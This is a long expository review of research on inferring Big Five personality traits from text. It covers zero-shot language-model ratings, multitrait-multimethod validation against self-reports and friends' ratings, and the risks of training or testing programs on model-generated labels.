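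The results for extraversion are even odder. The programs' extraversion scores correlated between .12 and .22 with high school grades, although self-rated extraversion was unrelated to grades. In each case, the correlation was at least as strong as the one for the programs' conscientiousness scores. Perhaps students with better grades had more to say in the interview.

The students reported their own grades, which might favour self-ratings, because someone who exaggerates their diligence may also exaggerate their grades. But they also reported their own test scores, and self-rated conscientiousness was almost unrelated to most of those. Hickman and colleagues did not examine how scores from the programs trained on self-reports related to grades, because those scores agreed too poorly with the self-reports, so the study can't show which label would have produced the better predictor of grades.

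## Labels produced by language models

Large language models can rate a writer's personality from text without training on labelled examples, a method known as zero-shot scoring. A researcher who wants to know how 10,000 blogs come across therefore no longer needs to hire readers. Different models usually give the same person similar ratings, but these ratings often agree only weakly with the person's own questionnaire scores, and results vary widely between studies.

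The quality of a rating depends on what researchers use it for. Suppose a language model reads Maya's blog and gives her a T score of 43 for extraversion. As a prediction of her questionnaire score, 43 is badly wrong, because she scored 60. To justify using the model's ratings as predictions of questionnaire scores, researchers need to show that the ratings agree with many people's self-reports.

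The model's answer of 43 is a good substitute for a human annotator's rating, because the strangers who read the blog also found her reserved. To justify this use, researchers need to compare the model with human annotators on the same texts, not with self-reports, and show that it agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with one another.

Researchers can also use a language model's ratings as labels to train a second program. This requires more evidence, because the second program will learn the language model's mistakes. Researchers would have to show that the ratings track what the second program is meant to measure, and that the mistakes aren't associated with particular ways of writing.

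### Early tests against self-reports

Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave ChatGPT the last 200 status updates from each of 1,000 myPersonality users who had completed the 100-item questionnaire. ChatGPT's personality ratings correlated .29 with self-reports on average, and between .22 and .33 for single traits. Programs trained on thousands of labelled texts did about equally well in the 2021 meta-analysis, with correlations of .26 to .30.

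Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, told ChatGPT 4 to act as a social psychologist and score each trait from −0.5 (does not apply) to +0.5 (applies). They used texts from the Essays corpus and a collection of tweets. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, the best correlations were .25 to .29. Some prompts also asked the model to state its confidence in each score, but this predicted accuracy poorly.

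Anyone can download the essays together with their labels, so a language model's training data may include both. If the model had memorised the labels, though, the correlations would probably be much higher.

### Streams of thought and video diaries

The most favourable results come from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). People in one sample said whatever came into their heads, and people in the other recorded short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, then read the transcripts. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the models had to answer personality questions as each person would.

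Wright and colleagues compared the models' agreement with self-reports against three benchmarks:

- agreement between people's self-reports and other people's reports about them
- agreement between questionnaires and ecological momentary assessment, in which people report what they are doing and feeling several times a day
- the accuracy of programs trained specifically to predict personality

The models matched or exceeded these benchmarks. Some models did better than others, but the average of all seven models' scores agreed best with self-reports, presumably because some of each model's errors cancelled out. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, including stress, social behaviour and whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment.

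This is good evidence that everyday speech contains a lot of information about how people describe themselves. The strength of the relationship is less clear, because the study included only a little over 160 people. With a sample of 160, an observed correlation of .40 is compatible with a true value from about .26 to .52, and each of the study's two samples was smaller than that.

The University of Michigan release suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later says that the study did not compare AI with the judgments of friends or family. Even a direct comparison would favour the model if self-reports were the standard. If Maya's friend doubts her view of herself, the friend's ratings will agree less with her self-report, while a model that takes that view from her diary will be scored as accurate.

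The mental health results are encouraging because they don't depend on a personality questionnaire. But a diary can contain the outcome. If someone mentions their therapist, the model can predict that they are in treatment without estimating their neuroticism.

### Weaker and mixed results

Other recent studies have found much lower agreement. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, asked 374 people in workplace training which character in a picture was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which characters they liked most and least. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2 then rated transcripts of their answers.

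*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 American adults about the previous day and stressful or positive experiences. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each of 33 people and then scored them.

The table gives each study's correlations with self-reports. The first column repeats the earlier figures for human readers, who judged strangers from their writing.

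| Trait | Human readers | Facebook posts, average of two models (Marengo) | Picture task, GPT-5.4 (Yang) | Interviews, GPT-5 mini (Zhu, 2026) | Conversations, Gemini (Matšenas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .32 | .23 | .46 | −.09 | .58 |
| Agreeableness | .03 | .14 | .18 | .07 | .38 |
| Conscientiousness | .11 | .17 | .09 | .16 | .42 |
| Neuroticism | .07 | .13 | .13 | −.03 | .44 |
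| Openness | .07 | .20 | .14 | −.03 | .46 |

The conversational test has the highest figures but by far the smallest sample. With 33 people, the .38 for agreeableness could reflect a true correlation anywhere from .04 to .64. Some of the test's questions were also similar to questionnaire items, such as one that asked whether people would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Everyone filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so they may have remembered what they had just said about themselves.

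Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods "statistically equivalent" for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because the average scores did not differ significantly. As they acknowledge, a test on 33 people can easily miss a real difference. Even if the averages were identical, individuals could still have received the wrong scores.

### Why the results differ so much

The text seems to matter most. In the picture task, the same model read the same people's answers and did far better on extraversion than on the other four traits. The questionnaire was reliable for all five, with alphas of .82 to .89, so random error in the labels can't explain the difference. People who explain which character they resemble among friends say a lot about how sociable they are. They have less reason to mention their worries, and may prefer not to at a work training session.

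A text can also describe an unusual week. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same interviews, describes a participant whose week had been full of recruitment events, group activities and friends. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the participant's own rating was 2.0. Daily diaries may work better partly because they cover more than one occasion.

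Longer text helps up to a point. When Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 words, they rose to about .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness. The full interviews, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, did not produce higher correlations.

Chatbots may also be making texts less informative about their writers' personalities. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a study in which people completed a questionnaire about their personal traits and submitted some writing. Researchers could determine those traits less accurately after a language model had edited the writing. The edits may also bias ratings. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, seven language models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally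 stable than 70 humans did. If they edit other people's writing to sound that way too, anxious writers may be rated as calmer than they are.

#### Short questionnaires

Marengo and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire with two statements per trait. Its alphas ranged from .32 for agreeableness to .70 for extraversion. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation for openness from .20 to .20 / √.42 = .31, and the other four to between .18 and .27. Alpha probably underestimates the reliability of two statements chosen to cover different parts of a trait, so the corrected figures may be slightly too high. The short questionnaire therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between this study and the better results.

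The interview studies used another ten-item questionnaire, the BFI-10, with alphas of .43 to .69. Low reliability can weaken a strong correlation but can't reduce it to zero, so it doesn't explain the near-zero results for neuroticism, openness and extraversion.

These labels may have another problem besides their length. The interviewees' average scores were 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness on a scale from 1 to 5. People usually rate themselves above the midpoint on both, and Yang and Li's participants averaged about 3.6 and 3.5 on the same scale. The interviewees may have been unusual, or one or more of the five studies that supplied the interviews may have scored some answers in the wrong direction.

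Zhu and colleagues (2026) got very different results when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80 percent of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlations were .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. They conclude that models need training on questionnaire scores before they can predict them well. That is plausible, and Chawota and colleagues also found that zero-shot scoring performed worst. But the five studies recruited different people, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and asked them different questions. A model can easily recognise a firefighter's interview. If firefighters' average score differed from that of the other groups, whether for real reasons or through a scoring error, the model could predict much of the variation without learning anything about individual firefighters.

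A simpler program trained on only 82 people predicted conscientiousness with an average correlation of .58, which fell to .48 when it was trained on 414. Interviews with 82 people are probably too few to learn how conscientious people talk, but they could be enough to learn what firefighters talk about, so the program may have relied on differences between groups. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the decline may be due to a setting they did not tune. Testing the program within each group would show how much it had learned about individuals, but the published correlations combine all the groups.

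#### Prompts and text preparation

Asking a model to reason step by step before rating traits made little difference to accuracy in the interview studies, but it lowered the models' agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, three models scored .54 to .76 when they rated traits directly and .11 to .34 when they reasoned first.

Before the models rated the interviews, Zhu and colleagues (2025) removed punctuation and stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "of". The standard English list they used also includes "I", "am", "not" and "very", so "I am not very outgoing" becomes "outgoing". This could have seriously misled the models and may be one reason why no correlation exceeded .27. The 2026 study kept the interviews in conversational form for zero-shot scoring and still found almost no agreement, so the preprocessing can't be the only reason.

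The choice of model seems to matter less than the text. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2 were almost equally accurate on extraversion in the picture task (.46 and .47), and so were GPT-4o and Gemini on the Facebook posts (.22 and .21). Newer models may pick up subtler signs of personality, but only if the text contains them.

### Good scores from lopsided predictions

Some of the spread in results comes from how researchers measure success. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four small open models whether each Big Five trait was present in a text. They argue that accuracy scores can hide what a model is doing.

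Take 1,000 invented essays, half by writers labelled "high" on agreeableness and half by writers labelled "low". Two models both get 600 right:

| | Correct among 500 "high" writers | Correct among 500 "low" writers | Accuracy | Writers the model calls "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 300 | 60% | 500 |
| Model B | 480 | 120 | 60% | 860 |

A model's recall for a group is the share of that group it labels correctly. Di Cursi and colleagues recommend reporting recall for both agreeable and disagreeable writers. Model A's recall is 60 percent for each group, while Model B, which labels nearly everyone agreeable, has a recall of 96 percent for agreeable writers and 24 percent for disagreeable ones. They also found that longer prompts, with trait descriptions and lists of typical adjectives, reduced unusable answers but made the models more likely to label a trait as present.

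Unequal groups make this worse, as in the small myPersonality sample. In Di Cursi and colleagues' version of PANDORA, a model that always predicted low agreeableness would be 81 percent accurate.

The conclusion that current models are not ready for personality prediction is stronger than the test results justify. The simple prompt was an instruction to evaluate the content of the text and not the person, but the labels describe the person. The median PANDORA text was also only 25 words long. A model could correctly report that a 25-word comment shows no sign of extraversion and still be marked wrong because the comment's author is an extravert.

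Measures for continuous scores can mislead too. Marengo and colleagues report a "predictive *R*²" of .72 for openness, although the correlation was only .20. Their measure compares the models' errors with those of random guesses from 1 to 7, which are often far off. Guessing the average openness score for every user would have scored at least .55.

Yang and Li used the ordinary *R*², which compares a model with guessing the average, and GPT-5.4 scored below zero on every trait except extraversion. Its ratings ranked people slightly better than chance, but were further from their actual scores than the average would have been. They also report that it strongly overrated the agreeableness of disagreeable people, who averaged 2.4 on a nine-point scale but received an average rating of 6.8. Most of that 4.4-point error is unsurprising, because any program that can barely tell people apart will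 rate those at the extremes near the middle. Guessing the sample average of 6.1 for everyone would have overrated this group by 3.7 points.

### Human annotators and models on the same texts

Few studies have had people and language models rate the same texts and checked both sets of ratings against self-reports. In an early one by Derner and others, described by Di Cursi and colleagues, 155 Czechs each wrote four texts of about 200 words: a cover letter, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. They filled in a Big Five questionnaire about themselves, and their partners filled it in about them. Two outside raters and ChatGPT then judged each writer as low, medium or high on each trait.

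Di Cursi and colleagues report that the human raters and the partners consistently outperformed ChatGPT, although the original paper calls ChatGPT's performance competitive. The partners knew the writers personally, so the fair comparison is with the two raters. ChatGPT also showed a positivity bias, often answering "high" and rarely "low". Cover letters may encourage this bias because people write them to look capable and pleasant, but the human raters read the same letters.

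Later results suggest that the bias depends on the text as well as the model. In the 2025 interview study, the models rated nearly 300 more of the 518 people "high" on each of agreeableness and conscientiousness than had rated themselves "high", although the odd labels may explain part of this. With the Facebook posts, the models underrated people on the same two traits. Researchers therefore can't correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

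*Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human annotators and with a program built for the task, using simulated interviews with 685 people. The language models were about as valid as the specialised program, or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the newer studies in the table did not include human readers, so we can only roughly compare their results with those of readers who judged other texts. In that comparison, models are somewhat better than untrained readers on agreeableness and openness, but have no clear advantage on extraversion.

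Models' ratings are much more consistent than people's. When Marengo and colleagues repeated the same prompt ten times, the reliability of a single rating was .90 to .98 for Gemini and .64 to .89 for GPT-4o. Averaging the ten ratings raised both to about .95 or higher. Repeating a prompt is comparable to having one annotator rate the same text again, so it shows that the rating is repeatable but not that a different sample of the person's writing would lead to the same rating. The models' combined ratings of each person's posts from two successive years correlated only .44 to .60.

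Different models also agree with each other more than different human readers do. Ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini of the same year's posts correlated .53 to .78, depending on the trait. Agreement between single human readers in the pooled studies was only .21 to .29. A researcher who needs reproducible labels will get them with less effort from a model.

Stereotypes affect both human and language model ratings. Human raters in the mock interviews seemed to mistake an educated way of speaking for diligence, and language models learn from text written by people with such assumptions. A model that reads only a transcript can often guess someone's age or gender from what they say, even though it can't see their face. Peters and Matz found smaller errors for women and younger people on several traits. Wright and colleagues did not examine whether accuracy differed by age, gender or race.

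This kind of bias is easier to check for in a model than in a human annotator, because a person who has read one version of a transcript will remember it when rating another. With a model, researchers can change "my wife" to "my husband" in the transcript, run the model again and see whether the ratings change.

Ratings from language models cost much less than ratings from trained people, so studies can collect many more of them. Marengo and colleagues collected 48,560 sets of ratings for posts by 1,214 people, with two models each rating each of two years of posts ten times. Zhang and colleagues' 12 trained raters produced at least 1,938 sets for the mock job applications.

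Model ratings are a reasonable substitute for human ratings when the target is the impression a text makes, provided researchers check a sample against human ratings of the same kind of text. They don't replace questionnaires. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* that, for assessments with serious consequences, the models are useful aids but not substitutes for validated tests.

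### When models agree with one another

Seven language models could all rate Maya as reserved and all be wrong, because they base their ratings on the same blog and were trained on much of the same internet text. If they all treat long, careful sentences as a sign of introversion, they will all make the same mistake about her.

The Facebook study shows that models' ratings can agree closely with each other without measuring the trait well. For extraversion, the two models' ratings, averaged over both years, correlated .83 with each other but only .21 and .22 with self-reports. Some of that gap is due to errors in the self-reports. If the trait accounts for 45 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the models' ratings reflect none of people's biases about themselves, each model's ratings correlate about .32 with the trait. Two models that had only the trait in common would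 then correlate about .32 × .32 = .10 with each other. Even if the trait accounted for just 30 percent of the variance, that correlation would be about .15, still far below .83.

The rest of the .83 must come from something else that both models respond to in the posts, perhaps how lively the posts sound or how often someone shares photographs of parties. Marengo and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that both models capture similar signals relevant to personality, but it shows only that the signals are similar.

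This also limits what researchers can gain by adding models. If each model's ratings correlate *r* with self-reports and the models correlate *ρ* with one another, the average of *k* models correlates with self-reports at

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

For the two models and extraversion, this gives .215 × √(2 / 1.83) = .22, close to the .23 that Marengo and colleagues observed. With a hundred equally similar models, the correlation would be only .24, because averaging removes only the errors that the models don't share.

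Averaging the scores of several models raises their correlation with self-reports more when the models agree less. If seven models each correlated .35 with self-reports and .50 with one another, their average would correlate .46 with self-reports. If they instead correlated .90 with one another, the average would correlate only .37 with self-reports.

### Training and testing on a model's labels

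Many of the errors in a person's questionnaire score are unrelated to their writing, so they average out in training. A language model's label is inferred from the writing itself, so its errors can follow patterns in the text, and a predictor trained on such labels can learn those errors.

A language model computes its label from the blog alone, so apart from small variations between runs, all of its errors depend on the blog's content and Maya's style. If the model mistakes long sentences for reserve, it will do so for thousands of other writers, and a program trained on its labels will learn to treat long sentences as a sign of introversion. The program may not reproduce all of the model's quirks, but the labels contain no information about how any of these people behave when they aren't writing.

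Testing a program against labels produced by a language model hides the errors in those labels. Suppose a language model's extraversion ratings correlate .40 with the trait, and researchers use them as the correct answers in a test. A program that measured extraversion perfectly would score only .40. One that copied the language model's ratings exactly would score 1.00, even though its own correlation with the trait is also .40. Checking the results with a second language model won't help much if the two models have the same biases.

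The test on simulated life stories has this circularity. PANDORA avoided it by discarding scores that other programs had computed from text.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by using information from outside the text. Yang and Li had language models extract specific evidence from each transcript, such as signs that someone checks their work, and then trained an ordinary statistical model to predict questionnaire scores from it. With DeepSeek, the average correlation rose from .17 to .26, and the average *R*² from −.17 to .07. They can't tell how much of this improvement came from organising the evidence and how much from training on questionnaire scores. Training on those scores also reintroduces the biases in people's views of themselves, but these at least have a different source from the language model's mistakes.

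## Testing text scores against several sources

Self-reports, friends' ratings, readers' impressions and language models' labels all contain errors, but not all the same ones. Researchers can therefore test a text score without knowing anyone's true personality by checking whether it agrees with several sources that are unlikely to share errors.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out the standard way to test scores against several sources. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Two extraversion scores may agree because both measure extraversion or because the two methods have something in common. To find out which, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate every score with every other.

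Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. By that standard, agreement between two language models scoring the same Facebook posts is mostly evidence of reliability.

### Two traits and three sources

The correlations below are invented for an example in which several hundred writers fill in a questionnaire, a friend rates each writer, and a program trained on other people's self-reports scores the writers' texts. Bold figures are correlations between two sources' scores for the same trait.

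| | Self: extraversion | Self: conscientiousness | Friend: extraversion | Friend: conscientiousness | Text: extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self: conscientiousness | .20 | | | | |
| Friend: extraversion | **.50** | .10 | | | |
| Friend: conscientiousness | .12 | **.45** | .25 | | |
| Text: extraversion | **.40** | .17 | **.25** | .10 | |
| Text: conscientiousness | .18 | **.35** | .12 | **.20** | .45 |

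The bold figures are all clearly above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. But the text scores for extraversion correlate more strongly with self-reports (.40) than with friends' ratings (.25). If self-reports and friends' ratings were equally accurate and the program had learned only the trait, the two correlations would be about the same. The gap suggests that the program has also learned something about how people see themselves.

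For discriminant validity, each bold figure should be higher than the correlations between different traits from different sources, and here they all are. For example, text scores and friends' ratings correlate .25 for extraversion, compared with .10 and .12 across traits.

A score should also correlate more strongly with another source's score for the same trait than with its own source's score for a different trait. Self-reports and friends' ratings pass this test, because the same-trait correlations between them (.50 and .45) are well above the different-trait correlations within each source (.20 and .25). The text scores fail, because the program's extraversion scores correlate .45 with its own conscientiousness scores but only .40 with self-reported extraversion. The program seems to give many people a generally good or bad score and adjust it a little for each trait.

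Finally, the traits should correlate with one another in the same pattern in every source. Two traits are too few to test this, but with all five, researchers could check, for example, whether neuroticism and extraversion correlate negatively in each source.

Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated .63 to .78 with one another, but only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same four traits. From the ratings alone, a reader might have concluded that polite children were also honest and hard-working, but the raters may simply have liked some children more than others.

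Marsh et al. updated the method to use latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the measures would correlate without random measurement error. This makes it easier to compare sources that differ in reliability, but it doesn't remove a bias that two sources share.

### A correlation without single-rater bias

Researchers often want to know how strongly two characteristics are related in people, not just in their questionnaire answers. When the same person reports both characteristics, that person's biases can make the two look more closely related than they are, while random errors make them look less related.

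Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024), in *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, deal with both problems by correlating one rater's score for the first characteristic with another rater's score for the second. McCrae and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to separate bias from real links between facets. Disagreement between the raters still lowers the correlation, so Mõttus and colleagues divide by how well the raters agree on each characteristic:

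r_true = √(r(x self, y friend) × r(x friend, y self)) / √(r(x self, x friend) × r(y self, y friend))

The square root of the product of two numbers is their geometric mean, a kind of average. The numerator is the average correlation between different traits across raters, and the denominator is the average agreement between raters on the same trait. The ratio resembles the usual correction for attenuation, with agreement between raters in place of reliability.

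For extraversion and conscientiousness in the invented table, the calculation is:

√(.12 × .10) / √(.50 × .45) = .110 / .474 = .23

The correlation in self-reports alone was .20, so bias and random error nearly cancelled out, though they won't always do so. Mõttus and colleagues note that in ordinary studies the broad traits explain about 30 percent of the variance in life satisfaction. They applied their formula to 20,886 Estonian speakers and two smaller samples, and included many narrow traits as well as the Big Five. Personality then predicted life satisfaction with a corrected correlation of up to about .80 to .90, which means it explained 64 to 81 percent of the variance.

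Unlike McCrae's estimate of the true-score share, the formula doesn't require self-reports and friends' ratings to be equally accurate. If friends' ratings contain half as much of the trait as self-reports do, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion, so the result stays the same.

The method assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated, so a mistake that a friend has picked up from the writer can still distort the result. It also assumes that both raters are judging the same trait. The result is unstable when agreement is low. If the cross-trait correlations are .05 and the raters agree at .10, the result is .50, but if chance lowers the agreement to .07, it rises to .71.

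#### When one of the sources is a text score

Replacing the friend with a text score breaks these assumptions. With self-reports and text scores from the same table, the calculation is:

√(.18 × .17) / √(.40 × .35) = .175 / .374 = .47

Extraversion and conscientiousness can't have a true correlation of both .23 and .47 in the same people. The higher figure probably arises because the program mixes the two traits together. If it gives higher extraversion scores to people who write like conscientious people, those scores will correlate with self-reported conscientiousness, and the formula will treat the mixture as a real relationship between the traits. A program trained on self-reports may also have learned the writers' biases, in which case its errors aren't independent of theirs.

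Testing the text score against ratings from two friends is safer. Suppose the two friends' extraversion ratings correlate at .50, and the text scores correlate at .25 with each friend's ratings. The text scores' correlation with whatever the friends' ratings share is then .25 / √.50 = .35. This calculation doesn't use self-reports, so the program gets no credit for copying them. It still gets credit for any mistake that both friends make and that also shows in the text.

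### Facebook posts and outside evidence

Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) published the most thorough test of this kind in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*. They trained a regression on the status updates and self-reports of 66,732 myPersonality users and tested it on 4,824 others. Its predictions had an average correlation of .38 with self-reports, and the correlation was higher for people who had taken the 100-item questionnaire (.41) than the 20-item one (.34).

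For 745 of the test users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them.

| Trait | Text and self-report | Friend and self-report | Text and friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .46 | .25 | .30 |
| Conscientiousness | .34 | .30 | .20 |
| Extraversion | .43 | .39 | .24 |
| Agreeableness | .38 | .30 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | .35 | .34 | .20 |
| Average | .39 | .32 | .24 |

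The text scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as the friends' ratings did, but the friends answered only two questions per trait. Park and colleagues note that ratings by well-acquainted informants usually correlate with self-reports at .40 to .60.

The text scores had an average correlation of .24 with friends' ratings (last column), which is higher than we would expect if they were just a noisy copy of the questionnaire scores, including people's mistakes about themselves. In that case, they would agree with friends only because self-reports do, and the correlation would be about .39 × .32 = .12, or .12 / .70 = .18 if the questionnaire had a reliability of .70. The text scores therefore seem to contain proportionally more of what friends see than the questionnaire scores do, as we would expect if some of people's biases about themselves averaged out in training.

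Another possible explanation is that the friends, who were on Facebook, had read the same status updates the program analyzed. If Maya's updates make her sound livelier than she is, her friend and the program could both overrate her. Ratings from friends who had never seen the updates would be a better test.

Retest results were good. Scores from two consecutive six-month periods correlated .70 on average, which is within the normal range for questionnaires.

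Discriminant validity was worse. The average correlation between different traits, ignoring sign, was .29 for text scores and .19 for self-reports. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated .44 in the text scores and .17 in the self-reports. Text scores for agreeableness therefore correlated more strongly with text scores for conscientiousness than with self-reported agreeableness (.35), as in the invented table. Park and colleagues suggest that the two traits share vocabulary. People who score high on either trait use words like "great" and "wonderful", and people who score low use words like "damn" and "bullshit".

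They also compared text scores and self-reports on 14 outside criteria, including life satisfaction, impulsiveness, number of Facebook friends and personality ratings by friends. The two measures had broadly similar patterns of correlations with these criteria, but the correlations were usually stronger for self-reports. Most of the criteria were also self-reported, which gives self-reports an unfair advantage.

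Some of the individual results show what the text scores are missing:

| Trait and criterion | Self-report | Text score |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and number of Facebook friends | .18 | .23 |
| Openness and liberal politics | .32 | .22 |
| Conscientiousness and life satisfaction | .29 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness and impulsiveness | −.43 | −.10 |
| Agreeableness and liberal politics | −.01 | −.19 |

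As expected, people who rate themselves as more conscientious also report being less impulsive, but the text scores for conscientiousness hardly show this relationship. People's self-image may affect both sets of self-reports, which could explain some of the difference. But the correlation drops much more than it does for life satisfaction, which was also self-reported. Among 348 people who had answered a longer questionnaire, the text scores for conscientiousness correlated .29 with the achievement-striving facet but only .08 with cautiousness. The program therefore seems to detect ambition much better than self-control.

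The result for agreeableness and politics shows how judging scores by how much they predict can mislead. Self-reported agreeableness was unrelated to political views, but the text scores were lower for liberals, perhaps because liberal users swore more. This correlation is useful for predicting politics, but it suggests that the text score is measuring something other than agreeableness.

#### Likes compared with friends' judgements

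A better-known study used the same Facebook app but no text. In *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) trained models on users' Likes, the pages and products they endorsed on Facebook. The models' scores correlated .56 with self-reports, compared with .49 for friends' ratings.

The title overstates this result, because accuracy here means agreement with self-reports. The models were trained on thousands of other people's self-reports, while the friends relied only on their own opinions.

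Youyou and colleagues also compared the scores with life outcomes, which is fairer to the friends. The models predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did, and predicted some of them better than self-reports did. But Likes can reveal an outcome directly. People who like a left-wing politician's page tend to be left-wing, and a model can use that pattern without any information about their openness. The study is good evidence that Likes are informative, but it doesn't show that the useful information is about personality, or how well language would predict the same outcomes.

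### Chatbot interviews

Other researchers have collected new text for this purpose. For *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (2023), Fan, Sun and colleagues had 1,444 students talk to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and answer a 300-item IPIP questionnaire. They trained a program to predict the questionnaire scores from the conversations. For 407 of the students, they also obtained grades from the university and peer ratings of how well each student had adjusted to college.

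In the test sample, the program's scores correlated .48 on average with self-reports of the same trait. But its scores for different traits correlated .35 with one another, and Fan and colleagues judged their discriminant validity relatively poor. The scores also predicted grades and adjustment only weakly.

According to K-State (2023), extraversion was one exception, because the program's scores predicted both outcomes better than self-reports did. Outgoing students plausibly settle in more easily, but the better prediction of grades is harder to explain, since extraversion has little to do with them. Programs trained on interviewers' ratings in the mock job interviews showed the same odd result. In both cases, the "extraversion" score may partly reflect how fluently people express themselves or how much effort they put into their answers.

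Two smaller studies had similar results. *Beyond Scales and Essays* compared chatbot interviews, short essays and rating scales in 189 people, using Campbell and Fiske's approach. Scores from both kinds of text agreed well with the rating scales but did not separate the traits as clearly. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults how they had behaved in particular situations at work. A language model's scores performed about as well as human ratings, but people gave the chatbot much shorter answers than others had given human interviewers. Sylvara and colleagues conclude that the method affected the scores more than the traits did.

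In both studies, the text scores predicted some outcomes, such as perceived job performance or helpful behaviour at work, better than questionnaires did. But the participants had reported these outcomes themselves, and someone who tells a chatbot how helpful they are to colleagues will probably report the same on a form.

IBM Watson Personality Insights, a commercial product, did much worse. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessments Using Video Interviews*, compared its scores with self-ratings and observers' ratings. They found no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness. The correlations for neuroticism were in the wrong direction, so using the scores to select calm applicants might have been worse than choosing at random.

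### Can language be judged on its own terms?

Nearly all these programs learned from self-reports, and some psychologists think that is the wrong goal. Boyd and Pennebaker (2017), in *Language-based Personality*, call it "conceptually problematic" to treat questionnaire scores as ground truth. (Pennebaker is one of the psychologists who began the Essays corpus.) They argue that:

1. A questionnaire records people's theories about themselves, which often match their behaviour poorly.
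2. A program trained to predict the answers can therefore learn only those theories.
3. A trait score is also a summary of many separate habits of thought, feeling and behaviour, and predicting the summary doesn't explain any of them.
4. The way people use words is stable over time, is internally consistent, differs between people and predicts behaviour, which is what psychologists ask of any personality measure.

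They conclude that researchers should stop looking for a gold standard and treat language as one aspect of personality, alongside self-reports and biology. A researcher might measure how often Maya writes about herself, other people or unpleasant feelings, and study what each habit is related to, instead of estimating her neuroticism score.

The second step is too strong. A program can learn the trait from biased labels if the biases don't show in the text, and Park and colleagues' results with friends suggest that this happens to some extent. But the third step is persuasive, because a single score for conscientiousness hid that Park's program detected ambition but missed self-control.

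The main objection is that a measure cannot be shown to measure personality unless it is linked to other evidence. A person's use of commas may also be stable and distinctive without being a personality trait. Predicting behaviour is useful evidence but not sufficient, because vocabulary can predict grades by reflecting ability or education rather than personality. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, a word habit counts as a sign of anxiety only if it correlates with other signs, such as what people report feeling or how they behave under stress.

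Boyd and Pennebaker give an example of this. Carey and colleagues found that narcissists don't say "I" more than others do, though many people had assumed they did. They could test the assumption only because they had a way of telling who was narcissistic that didn't rely on the use of "I".

Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz (2023) run into the same difficulty in *Beyond rating scales*. They argue that mental health assessment should move from rating scales to natural language, partly because language carries more information. When they asked 100 people how they were feeling, the open answers scored 366 on an index of diversity, compared with 77 for answers to a 20-item scale. They acknowledge that the extra information may be irrelevant to what a psychologist wants to measure. Their evidence that language models can pick out the relevant part includes correlations of up to .85 with rating scales,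 which they want to replace.

Boyd and Pennebaker are right that self-reports shouldn't be the final test of a language measure, but the measure still needs to be compared with them, as well as with friends' ratings and behaviour.

### A dataset for testing text scores

Researchers could settle many of these questions with about 1,000 well-documented writers. With that many, a correlation of .25 has a margin of error of about ±.06, compared with ±.13 for 200 writers. Researchers should keep the 1,000 writers for testing, and can train programs on larger, cheaper collections that have only self-reports.

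Each person would write two texts on different topics, some weeks apart. They would do this before seeing any questionnaire, because they might otherwise repeat its wording or try to live up to their results. They would then answer a 120-item questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, to show how much of each score is random error. The researchers should publish the answers to individual statements as well as the totals.

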